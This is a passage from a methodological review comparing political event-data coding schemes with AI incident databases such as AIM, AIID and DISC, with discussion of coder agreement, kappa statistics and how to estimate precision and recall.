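3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, this time from their text. The cluster takes the most common label among its articles, so a supposed incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.
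4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, severity, country and people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen according to how highly the outlets rank in their own countries.
5. The same model checks whether AIM already has an entry for the event.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the OECD may have replaced them since.

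The first filter can miss incidents because it uses only the summary. If a summary focuses on a company's falling share price and leaves out the injury that caused the fall, the small model may discard the cluster before any model reads the articles. The vote can also go wrong. If a cluster contains two newspaper articles warning that a delivery robot is dangerous and a third reporting the next day that it has hit someone, the two warnings outvote the report of the injury.

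The language model writes the summary and other details when the entry goes into AIM, usually within days of the event. If an injured person later dies, or investigators find that the AI system was not at fault, the entry may still give the original account. At the AIID, an editor can add later reports and revise the description.

AIM's older data also make trends harder to study. Before November 2024, AIM used different software and a looser definition that could count even a deviation from a system's expected performance. In September 2025 the OECD was still reclassifying the older entries by the new method. The OECD's description of AIM also gives two different figures for its output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another.

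### Quotations as evidence in DISC

When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases into DISC, they used a language model to screen the AIM events that the two human-edited databases lacked, rather than relying on AIM's own classification. The model reread each event's summary and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. AIM still supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents in DISC.

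Claude Opus 5.5 then coded every incident from a packet containing the database entries and the full text of the linked articles. It had to follow these rules:

- Every label needs a supporting quotation, copied character for character from the packet. A label is void if its quotation does not appear there.
- If no passage supports a value, the model enters "unknown". It may not fill the gap from general knowledge.
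- The model codes harm that the sources report, including harm alleged in a lawsuit, but not harm that someone merely fears.
- It treats the databases' own fields as claims to check and does not simply copy them.

The quotations guard against language models' tendency to invent plausible details. A simple program can check that a quotation appears in the source article, but a person has to check that it supports the label. Neither check can establish that the newspaper's report was accurate.

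DISC's definitions also differ from those of its sources. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers supplied. The AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, because its definition includes people who intentionally use a system. DISC lists only Meta, because it follows the EU AI Act, which defines a deployer as a party that uses a system under its own authority.

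DISC takes its risk types from the MIT repository and allows only one per incident, so the codebook has rules for incidents that could fit more than one type. A fabricated political video counts as disinformation if a campaign or a named political group was behind it. A single fake counts as false or misleading information if nobody has identified the people behind it. The category can therefore depend on how much journalists have found out, and a later article could change it even though the event is the same.

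### The Amazon robot and the bear repellent

On 5 December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. The can released capsaicin, the main ingredient of pepper spray. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and another 30 received treatment at the scene. DISC codes the incident like this:

| Label | Value | Evidence in the sources |
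|---|---|---|
| Start date | 5 December 2018 | (no quotation printed) |
| Deployer | Amazon | an article attributes the accident to one of Amazon's robots |
| Provider | unknown | no source names the maker of the machine |
| AI subject (who suffered the harm) | group of persons | 24 workers went to hospital |
| Harm type | physical injury | one worker was in critical condition and 30 more needed treatment |
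| Risk type | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | investigators found that an automated machine had accidentally punctured the can |
| Impact layer (where the harm arose) | the system's capabilities | officials said that a robot caused the accident |

The "unknown" is useful because it records that the sources do not settle who built the robot, even though a coder might suspect that Amazon did. Other labels involve more interpretation. The quotation about the puncture establishes that there was an accident, but the coder has to infer that the machine lacked robustness. A badly packed can or a poorly designed shelf might also have contributed.

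The quotations printed for this incident describe the machine as a robot or an automated machine, but none describes it as using AI. DISC's screening step applied only to AIM events, so the editors of the human-edited databases decided that this was an AI incident. The rule about quotations covers the labels but not this more important judgement.

DISC also has no field for the number of people injured. The quotations include this number, but a user could not sort the incidents by it.

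Now suppose that someone has to enter the same accident in a CAMEO record. A dictionary-based program would probably record nothing. In "a robot punctured a can", the subject is a robot and the object is a can, and neither is likely to be in a dictionary of political actors. A person could force the accident into the format, but none of CAMEO's 20 top-level categories is meant for accidents. The closest match for an act that injures people is physical assault:

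| Field | Forced value |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2018 |
| Source | Amazon, as an American business |
| Action | 182 (physically assault) |
| Target | American workers |

This record means that Amazon assaulted its workers. It omits the robot, the can and the fact that nobody intended any harm. A researcher could not distinguish the accident from company guards beating up strikers. CAMEO would do better with the aftermath because it has a category for investigations, so a program could easily code an article about officials investigating Amazon. The AIID would file that article under the original incident.

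The OECD has tried something close to this format. Before November 2024, AIM's software looked for sentences that linked two named things through an AI incident. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives the example of a sentence about a Tesla Model S that crashed into a parked car with its Autopilot software switched on and killed someone. The sentence could yield any of three records: Tesla and Autopilot, Tesla and the Model S, or Autopilot and the person who died. The first two leave out the victim, and the third leaves out Tesla. All three use the label "AI incident" in place of a verb, so they don't show what happened.

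### Where the two kinds of record fail to match

Most fields in event data have a rough equivalent in AI incident records:

| Event data | AI incident record | Bear-repellent example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | deployer or provider | Amazon; provider unknown | may have done nothing on the day |
| Target | harmed party | a group of workers | may be society as a whole |
| Action | failure or misuse | lack of robustness | coder must judge the cause |
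| Mode (happened, may happen or did not happen) | alleged, actual or possible harm | actual injury | combines two separate questions |
| Date | date on which harm began | 5 December 2018 | often unknown |
| No equivalent | AI system involved | warehouse robot | is neither actor nor target |

"Mode" here means what it does in Hu and colleagues' work. For AI incidents, it would have to cover both whether the harm occurred and how well established the facts are. A database needs two fields to distinguish a death that a lawsuit alleges and the company disputes from a near miss captured on video.

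The action is the hardest field to translate. An event coder who reads "complained" can record a complaint, but a coder recording an AI failure must decide whether the outcome was harmful and whether it would have happened without the system. Paeth and colleagues argue that the second question may be unanswerable, even for the company that runs the system. They cite an incident in which YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the 2020 American election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm, though the effect on public debate may have been serious.

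An AI incident database could avoid this problem by recording accusations as CAMEO does, noting who blames which system for what. That would make coding easier, but the totals would measure accusations, so companies that attract more criticism would appear to cause more harm.

Many incidents are hard to date because they last a long time. In the Dutch benefits scandal, nobody knows exactly when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued after the false accusations because some children had gone into foster care. AIID editors use the date of the event or of the first harm if they can find it, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit or the first public report. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish a start date for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the date in the database was typically 117 days after the harm began, and in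 a quarter of cases at least 485 days after. A monthly chart based on the database dates would put many incidents in the wrong year.

The AI system is usually closer to a weapon than to an actor or a target. The AIID has a separate field for it, which seems the best solution. MIT's taxonomy goes further and classifies AI as the main cause of 699 of the 988 incidents, whereas DISC names the organisations that provided or deployed the system. Both choices make sense for their purposes, because an engineer studying a warehouse accident needs to know what the robot did, while an injured worker's lawyer needs to know which organisation ran the warehouse.

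New kinds of failure also keep appearing. The AIID's page on the MIT taxonomy lists 23 subdomains, but DISC uses a newer version with a 24th, which covers harm from interactions between several AI agents. The AIID's editors have recently added classes for AI agents and coding assistants. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of techniques drawn up before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

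### What a fixed ontology would bring

The main advantage of a fixed ontology is that it makes records by different people in different years comparable. Researchers could follow one category over time or test two coders on the same task. They could also combine databases without first recoding thousands of incidents, which Allmendinger and colleagues had to do.

The choice of categories still affects the results. For incidents involving harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often a company's financial filings had failed to mention that kind of risk. The share was 98% when they used 24 risk types. It fell to 58% when they used only the seven broad domains, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to public information. An ontology with only broad categories would be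 easier to keep stable, but it would have hidden many of these omissions.

The OECD has proposed a common set of fields. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, AIM, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They grouped the criteria under eight headings, including details of the harm, the economic setting and the AI model. They then kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the four sources or added something essential. Three of the sources belong to the OECD, so a criterion could qualify on the first ground without appearing in the AIID.

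The framework is meant for governments and anyone else who reports an incident, and countries can add their own requirements. AIM already uses some of the framework's criteria, such as the industry and the people affected. The OECD plans to let the public submit incidents, which would test the framework in practice, but in September 2025 it was still developing the submission process.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. This makes reporting easier for people who know little about the system, such as a worker injured by a robot. However, two complete reports might have only those seven fields in common, which gives little basis for comparing countries. Databases can also fill in the same field differently. The AIID and DISC both have a "deployer" field, but they treat the hackers who took over Instagram accounts differently. A common framework needs worked examples and rules for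 close calls like those in DISC's codebook, and version numbers so that users can tell when a rule has changed.

Narrower databases would avoid some of these disagreements. In his 2026 talk, McGregor urged people to specify the type of incident they mean, such as security, safety or misuse. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database already covers a single kind of case, so its editors can write rules for synthetic media that don't also have to fit warehouse robots. Similarly, UCDP can define a fatal event without defining a diplomatic complaint.

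## How far coders agree on the same text

A simple way to check a dataset's coding is to have two people code the same article independently and compare their records. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group does this when several people code accounts of abuses, according to its *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)*. The check needs no list of correct answers. If the two records differ, either someone has made a mistake or the rules allow more than one answer.

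### Political events

The ICBe coders worked in unusually good conditions. They read careful histories instead of hurried news stories, and the experts were graduate students and postgraduates who had helped write the codebook. The novices were undergraduates who had attended workshops. For each label a coder gave a sentence, Douglass and colleagues calculated the share of the other coders who gave it the same label. Agreement on the top label was 31% among novices and 65% among experts. It rose to 73% after the team applied its consensus rule, but some of that rise is automatic because the rule removes labels that few coders chose. The measure is also strict, since two coders who recorded the same event but attached it to neighbouring sentences would count as disagreeing.

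The coders had to rate their own confidence, and it was low for 20% of sentences. In 45% of those cases they said the ontology had no good place for the event, in 40% that they needed more knowledge, and in 6% that the sentence was confusing. More training would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Some labels also overlapped. A promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles leave is also a threat to invade if they stay, and coders could reasonably choose either label. Coders also had personal habits, and some applied many labels while others applied only the best one. Such habits can bias results when coders divide up the work. If one person codes Syria and another codes Lebanon, differences in their habits will look like differences between the countries.

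News coding seems to be no easier. In *Automated Coding of Very Large Scale Political Event Data*, Schrodt and Yonamine (2012) estimate from experience and anecdotes from several projects that human coders can sustain about 70% accuracy at best. They also cite a test by King and Lowe in which coders chose the right detailed code only 25% to 50% of the time. In about 2002, VRA, a maker of commercial coding software, ran a substantial and well-designed exercise to produce a set of human-coded texts. No results appeared, apparently because the coders never came close to a consensus. The 70% estimate deserves some caution because Schrodt built automated coders and was arguing for them. But the experts on the ICBe team, which chose human coding, did not do much better.

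### AI incidents coded by people

People coding AI incidents agree fairly well on plain facts. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), two researchers separately decided whether each of 100 AIID incidents had happened at work, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.79.

Agreement is lower when coders have to judge what went wrong. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from AIM. The team measured agreement on a random 150 before the coders discussed their differences, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it. Krippendorff's convention supports firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between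 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional. Kappa was only 0.58 for a flag that marks a plausible worst case when the reports cannot confirm that harm occurred. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, which depends on intentions that a news report may not establish.

Coders find it even harder to agree on severity. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify AIID incidents under five schemes, including severity of harm and level of risk under the EU AI Act. In a pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports of 10 incidents. They followed the same instructions as the model and used no outside information. Each rated the severity of 10 types of harm per incident, which gave 100 pairs of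 ratings. Their kappa for severity was 0.31, even with a weighted version that gives partial credit for close ratings. Their kappa for the EU risk level was 0.56.

Raters agreed even less in *Farsight* (2024), where seven people rated 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. These raters were judging possible harms rather than news reports, but the result is consistent with MIT's. A chart of average severity over time would be based on ratings about which informed readers often disagree.

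Coders' expertise affects how far they agree, as it did for ICBe. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, which three coders used to tag five incidents. Their tags overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

### Language models compared with people

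Several teams have compared a language model's labels with people's:

| Study | Task | Sample | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | whether the incident happened at work | 100 incidents | κ = 0.79 | κ = 0.66, then 0.85 with a revised prompt |
| Mengesha and colleagues | injury or damage involving autonomous vehicles | 3 human raters | κ = 0.56 | κ = 0.69 |
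| Mengesha and colleagues | chatbots and self-harm | 4 human raters | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.81 |
| MIT | severity of harm | 10 incidents, 100 ratings | κ = 0.31 | at least 0.31 for several models |
| MIT | EU AI Act risk level | 10 incidents | κ = 0.56 | below 0 for four of eight models; at least 0.56 for the best one with a revised prompt |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | all DISC labels together | 100 incidents | one human coder only | κ = 0.92 |

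Older models did worse than people. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three people labelled 200 AIAAIC incidents for the actions organisations took to repair the harm and the parties involved. They agreed 93% of the time on the actions and 90% on the parties. GPT-4 Turbo matched their labels 87% and 79% of the time. In the exercise with five security incidents, the overlap between ChatGPT's tags and the human coders' was about 0.55.

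Mengesha and colleagues had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decide whether incidents matched a precisely worded question, such as how many crashes of autonomous vehicles on American roads caused injury or damage. People then judged a shuffled sample without seeing the model's answers. To match, an incident had to involve the right subject (an autonomous vehicle) and the right event (injury or damage). The model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other on the overall decision, but much less on whether the right event had occurred, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.80 between people. In the chatbot test, the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other on both the subject (0.41 against 0.51) and the event (0.83 against 0.87), but more on the overall decision. This is possible because each part allows the answer "indeterminate" while the overall decision is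 only yes or no, so some disagreements disappear when the parts are combined.

One model–human pair in the chatbot test agreed perfectly, and the team suspects the rater may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, average agreement would fall from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the human figure. The team ran one model once and describes the test as a sanity check, which seems right given how few raters there were.

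The 0.92 for DISC is the highest figure in the table, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model than the one Mengesha's team used. It also had a detailed codebook and had to quote evidence for every label. But there was only one human coder, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed with the first. The figure also pools all the labels. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a tenth of the incidents, and here Allmendinger and colleagues report each label separately, over three runs:

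| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Risk type | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| AI subject (who suffered the harm) | 0.76–0.83 |
| Impact layer (where the harm arose) | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

The figure for deployers varies so much between runs that a single run could have made this label look either reliable or doubtful. Counts of incidents by deployer are therefore less reliable than a reader would expect from the 0.92.

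### Whether a model is "as good as humans"

MIT concludes that models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five schemes in the pilot, but there are three reasons to discount this.

MIT compared the two reviewers with each other before they had discussed the incidents, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers settled on afterwards, which is an easier test. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of articles and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of articles. If their discussion then produces the correct labels, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match 80% of them, so it will seem more accurate than the people even though it is not. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. Mengesha's team avoided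 the problem by treating the model as one more rater and comparing it with each person individually.

Both teams also improved their prompts using the same incidents they tested them on. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues identified the main causes of the model's errors and added rules to prevent them. Kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.85 when they reran the same 100 incidents, and they then used the prompt on all 1,256 of their incidents. MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU risk ratings, especially where the ratings differed from the human consensus, and propose five clarifications. This is a sensible way to fix a prompt, but the new score partly measures how well the prompt fits those particular incidents. MIT acknowledges this and plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents.

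The human figure can also be too low to be a useful target. Several models reached 0.31 on severity, but a model with serious faults might reach it too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat the human figure most clearly, yet when MIT ran it three times on the same incident, it repeated its own rating only 69% of the time across the five schemes, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. An earlier check of the tracker, which then used a version of Claude Sonnet, gives a better idea of the size of the errors. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

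When people disagree because an article leaves out the facts they need, a consistent model will give the same rating every time, but that rating is no better supported by the text. The consistency may still help someone studying trends, because the model handles missing facts the same way for every year.

### How kappa can mislead

Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two people judged whether each of 100 summaries was complete. They agreed on 93, but kappa was only 0.19. Almost every summary was complete, so two people who each answered "complete" nearly every time would agree on about 91 by chance, leaving only about 9 on which they could improve on chance.

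Rowe and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low in such cases and also report Gwet's AC₁, which assumes much less agreement by chance and gives 0.92. They have a point. On another task, with only 14 posts, the raters agreed on 12 but kappa was zero, as it is whenever one rater gives the same answer every time.

But the low figure for summaries does reflect a real problem. The published numbers imply that one rater found three incomplete summaries, the other found six, and they agreed on only one. They agreed well on which summaries were complete but poorly on which were incomplete. A researcher studying a rare category, such as near misses or deaths, needs to know how well coders agree on those cases, which neither AC₁ nor the raw percentage shows. The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of each coder's choices.

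The same dependence makes it hard to compare kappas between studies. Mengesha's team deliberately sampled incidents that the model had classed as full, partial and non-matches. In the whole AIID, full matches for the chatbot question are rare (the model found two in 2024 and 12 in 2025), so the same raters could get a quite different kappa there.

Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa is 0.53 if only exact agreement earns credit, 0.63 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.74 if it grows with the square of that distance. One more exact agreement would have raised the last figure to 0.87. The raters' instructions specified the squared version in advance, which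 at least rules out choosing the highest figure afterwards.

MIT's EU risk ratings use the same squared weights and cover only 10 incidents, so small differences between models mean little. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on incidents and gets a weighted kappa of 0.20. Even with this somewhat larger sample, the 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, a range from worse-than-chance to moderate agreement.

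### Errors that coders share

Coders who misread a rule in the same way will still agree, and training can spread the misreading. Language models from the same developer are especially likely to share errors. Both of DISC's coders are Claude models, which probably have much of their training in common, so they may misread an ambiguous article in the same way. Allmendinger and colleagues resolved disagreements between the two models by hand, which corrects some mistakes but misses any that both models made in the same way. A model from another developer would be a better second coder, and a person would be better still.

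Disagreement between coders is therefore more informative than agreement. It shows which labels to recheck, and low agreement on a whole field shows that the field's definition needs work or that the sources don't contain enough information to code it. High agreement shows that coders can apply the rules consistently, which is necessary for any count of incidents.

### Broad and narrow categories

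Coders agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. In ICBe, agreement was 75% to 80% on the early questions, such as whether an event was a thought, a speech or an action, and 50% to 60% on the final questions about specific behaviours. In King and Lowe's test, accuracy was 55% to 70% for broad categories, much higher than for detailed codes.

Agreement is higher on broad categories partly because two coders who choose the same narrow code must also agree on the broad category that contains it. Guesses are also more likely to match when there are fewer options. The broad figures are still the relevant ones for researchers who need only broad categories. They can count armed actions with some confidence even if coders cannot agree on which were shows of force and which were deployments.

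Agreement depends on more than the number of options. DISC's risk type has 24 values and its impact layer has three, yet the two models agreed more on the risk type. The codebook's rules for close calls between risk types may explain part of this. A scam or a privacy breach may also be easier to recognise than whether a harm first arose in a system's capabilities or in people's use of it. Reducing the number of categories will not help much if the remaining ones depend on a vague distinction.

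Revising a coding scheme can raise agreement. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators rated how much offline harm social media posts could cause, and their agreement was only 0.25. The team then merged overlapping categories (race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent"), added new ones and clarified the instructions. Agreement rose to 0.53. Because the team made these changes together, the effect of merging alone is unknown.

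Incident databases can store a narrow label inside a broad one, as CAMEO and the MIT taxonomy do, and publish coder agreement at each level. Researchers could then use the narrow labels where coders agree well enough and the broad ones elsewhere. The narrow labels are worth keeping because broad categories alone can hide real differences, as they did when Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with company filings. Where coders still disagree, a database can also publish each coder's label, as the HarmPot team decided to do, so that users can see which incidents are contested.

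## Checking coded records against texts labelled by people

Researchers can check coding against a gold standard, a set of texts whose labels they treat as correct. This is a stronger check than measuring agreement between coders. The labels usually come from people who had more time or training than the coder being tested. People often disagree about the same text, so a coder that differs from the gold standard is sometimes right.

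### Protest records in GDELT and ICEWS

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because a researcher only has to open the articles behind a sample of records and see whether they report the event. GDELT's links let Wang and colleagues do this for protests on a large scale. They narrowed the records down in stages:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Protest records up to 2 July 2014 | 431,549 |
| Records with a valid link | 344,481 |
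| After filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates | 113,932 |
| Classified as actual protests | 49.5% of these, or about 56,400 |

In the last step, a trained classifier separated protests that had taken place from non-events and protests that were only planned. People who coded 1,000 records by hand found roughly the same share of real protests as in the classifier's output. About half of GDELT's protest records were therefore wrong even after a thorough cleaning.

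Wang and colleagues also state that only 21% of the valid links indicate a true protest. Their published counts give about 16% (56,400 of 344,481), and they do not explain the difference. Both figures treat duplicates as errors, so they suit someone who wants to count protests but understate how often a record's article is about a protest.

In ICEWS, about 80% of the records that passed a keyword filter were protests. The comparable figure for GDELT is 49.5%, since the 21% also counts everything the filters removed. Tests of the other 19 CAMEO categories found similar problems in both datasets.

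### ICEWS category by category

BBN, the company that wrote ICEWS's coding program ACCENT, published a more detailed evaluation in 2015. The supplemental appendix to *Human Rights in Space* (Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2021) summarises its results. Two people judged random samples of 500 records from each of CAMEO's 20 top-level categories. On average 75.6% were correct, but the figure ranged from 58.7% for demands to 88.1% for coercion. With 500 records per category, the sampling error is only about four percentage points, which is too small to explain that gap. At the rate found for demands, about four in ten of the demands recorded in ICEWS would be false.

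BBN was testing its own product, but the 80% that Wang and colleagues found for protests suggests that BBN's figures are roughly right. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and later paid for ACCENT's public release, states that ACCENT was more than twice as accurate as the coder ICEWS had used before.

Precision also depended on the language of the story. ICEWS translates foreign-language news into English by machine before coding it. Precision was 74.3% for a sample of English stories, 63.4% for Spanish and 61.7% for French.

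BBN also measured recall, with much worse results. People annotated 1,000 stories twice and another 1,100 once, with the second group chosen to include more of the rarer categories. ACCENT found 34% of the events they marked, or 24% if it also had to get the actors right. Some of this shortfall comes from the gold standard, since the annotators disagreed about the category roughly half the time. When BBN counted only events on which both annotators agreed about the actors, recall rose to 49%. ICEWS codes only the first six sentences of a story, so it also misses events mentioned only later.

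Together, the two averages imply that for every 100 events in the texts, ICEWS would hold roughly 34 correct records and 11 false ones. About three-quarters of its records would be correct, but a user who looked only at the records could not tell that the other 66 events were missing.

Averages can also hide a category that is almost entirely wrong. ICEWS contains 263 records coded "detonate nuclear weapons", though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A few may refer to real tests, but at most a few dozen tests have taken place since the data begin in 1995. Among more than 17 million records, these errors have no visible effect on overall precision, but they make the category useless to anyone studying nuclear weapons.

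### Errors in places and perpetrators

A record can identify the right event but get details such as its location wrong. Stundal and colleagues report that ICEWS assigns 85% of its events to a place more specific than a country, and that 78% of those places are correct, so about two-thirds of all its events have a correct location below the country level. An open-source program tested on news from Nigeria did worse when checked against human coding, failing to identify even the country in 30% to 70% of reports on protests, curfews and suicide bombings.

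Human-coded datasets also have such errors. Kristine Eck checked ACLED and UCDP GED records for Algeria in 1997 and Burundi in 2000. Between a quarter and a half of ACLED's events had at least one error, compared with 2% to 5% of UCDP GED's. The check is old and covers only two conflicts, so it is weak evidence of ACLED's accuracy today.

Sabine Otto reviewed UCDP GED's records of violence against civilians in Afghanistan and found that in 47% of them, coders may have blamed the Taliban for attacks whose perpetrators were unknown. The news reports were often vague about who was responsible and whether they had meant to kill civilians, and the coders apparently named the most likely culprit. AI incident editors face the same temptation to guess when an article does not name the developer of a harmful chatbot.

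### Why recall is harder to measure

Measuring recall requires finding the events that the coder missed, which are scattered among articles that produced no record or the wrong kind of record. A random sample of articles would contain few important events, because these are rare. In *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data* (2003), King and Lowe evaluated a commercial program, the VRA Reader, on Reuters news about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Among some 45,000 events, the program found 10,605 neutral comments, 35 threats of military attack and four apologies, so a person labelling a random sample would read, on average, more than 2,500 neutral comments for each apology.

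Checking a few records from every category the program used measures precision but not recall. If *M* is the category the program assigned and *T* the true one, precision is P(*T* = *i* | *M* = *i*), the chance that a recorded apology really is one. Recall is P(*M* = *i* | *T* = *i*), the chance that the program codes a real apology as one. The two can differ greatly. Suppose all four recorded apologies are genuine, so precision is perfect, but one in a thousand of the "neutral comments" is also an apology. The program has then missed about 11 apologies, and its recall is 4 out of 15, or 27%.

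King and Lowe kept the shortcut and corrected for it with Bayes' theorem:

P(*M* = *i* | *T* = *i*) = P(*T* = *i* | *M* = *i*) P(*M* = *i*) / Σⱼ P(*T* = *i* | *M* = *j*) P(*M* = *j*)

The sum at the bottom adds up the events that truly belong in category *i*, wherever the machine put them. Lowe and King, in *Some statistical methods for evaluating information extraction systems*, describe the procedure in three steps:

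1. Draw a few leads (the opening sentences of news stories) from each category the machine used, and have people decide which category is correct.
2. Run the machine over the whole corpus and count how often it used each category.
3. Weight the sampled leads by those counts, so that a sampled comment stands for many leads and a sampled apology for very few.

They sampled five leads from each of 157 categories, except for 36 categories with fewer than five, from which they took every lead. They added 25 leads in which the program had found an actor but could not classify the event, which they needed to estimate how many events it missed altogether. Eight graduate students, acting as the experts, coded the resulting 711 leads and checked one another's work until they agreed on all of them. Three undergraduates then coded the same leads for comparison.

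The design saves a lot of reading, but it cannot give a reliable figure for any single rare category. Each of the five sampled comments stands for more than 2,000 others. If one of them were an apology, the estimate would be that the program had missed more than 2,000 apologies; if none were, the estimate would be zero. Such estimates are right on average, although most individual ones are far off. King and Lowe sensibly report averages over many categories instead.

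On those averages, the program did about as well as the undergraduates. When all detailed categories counted equally, it chose the right one 26% of the time, compared with 23% to 32% for the students. When common categories counted for more, it scored 52% and the students 35% to 48%. It detected that a lead contained some event 93% of the time, within the students' range of 80% to 94%.

The exception was leads that contained no event. The students recognised at least 92% of these, but the program recognised only 23%. The published totals imply that about one lead in nine had no event, so roughly a tenth of the program's records came from such leads. This weakness would matter far more for AI incidents, because most news about AI does not describe an incident.

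### Estimating recall for an AI incident monitor

The same approach suits AIM. In an invented month on roughly AIM's scale, the software examines 30,000 news clusters, keeps 900 and rejects 29,100. People then read a random sample of each group:

| Group | Clusters | Sample | Real incidents in sample | Estimated real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 900 | 200 | 160 | 720 |
| Rejected | 29,100 | 500 | 2 | 116 |

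Precision is 160 / 200, or 0.80. The software found about 720 of an estimated 836 incidents, so its recall is about 0.86.

The recall estimate of 0.86 is much less certain than it looks because it depends on only two clusters. With two incidents found among 500 rejects, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Across all the rejects, that means between 14 missed incidents (a recall of 0.98) and 418 (a recall of 0.63). A recall of 0.98 would be excellent, but at 0.63 the monitor would miss more than a third of the incidents it processes.

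Each incident found among the sampled rejects adds 58 to the estimate of those missed, so one debatable decision can change recall considerably. If the readers decided that one of the two was only a warning about a possible harm, recall would rise to 0.93. If they found a third, it would fall to 0.80. Two people should therefore read every reject that looks at all like an incident. Even a sample with no incidents would not prove that the software misses nothing. If 0.6% of rejects were incidents, a sample of 500 could still contain none, and the software would be missing about 175 incidents a month.

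The best way to narrow the range is to read more rejects. If a sample of 2,500 contained 10 incidents, the estimate would still be 0.86, but the range would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.93. Most rejects would be quick to dismiss, so one person could perhaps read the sample in a few weeks. Reading more of the kept clusters would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the rejects.

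This figure would measure coding recall only for the 30,000 clusters. It would not include incidents in articles that never received an AI-related tag, or incidents that no newspaper reported.

The AIID is harder to test because it has no comparable set of rejected articles. Someone could reread the submissions that editors turned down, but most news articles about AI are never submitted. Recall among submissions would measure how consistently editors apply their rules, but not how much news about AI incidents volunteers overlook, which is probably the larger gap.

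### Language models as event coders

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tests language models on PLOVER's categories with 1,033 human-labelled examples. The model receives a text with two actors already marked and must choose which of 15 categories describes what the first did to the second. The choice can depend on whether an action has happened. For example, staging a hunger strike is PROTEST, announcing one is THREATEN, and ending one after negotiations is YIELD, which counts as cooperation.

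The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The language-model scores are averages over four open models.

| Coder | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Language models given only the category names | 0.457 |
| Language models given short definitions | 0.574 |
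| Language models given definitions, examples and rules for close calls | 0.633 |
| Universal PETRARCH, a dictionary-based program | 0.463 |
| Hu and colleagues' earlier system, with hand-written rules | 0.824 |

Given only the category names, the models did no better than the dictionary program. The fuller codebook helped all four models, for instance by specifying that "promised aid" is an agreement while "sent humanitarian supplies" is aid. It made little difference when the models only had to separate conflict from cooperation, raising the average score from 0.893 to 0.914. Hu and colleagues' system did best by a wide margin. It turns the codebook into statements, tests whether the text implies each one, and uses a decision tree to determine whether the action happened, was promised or stopped.

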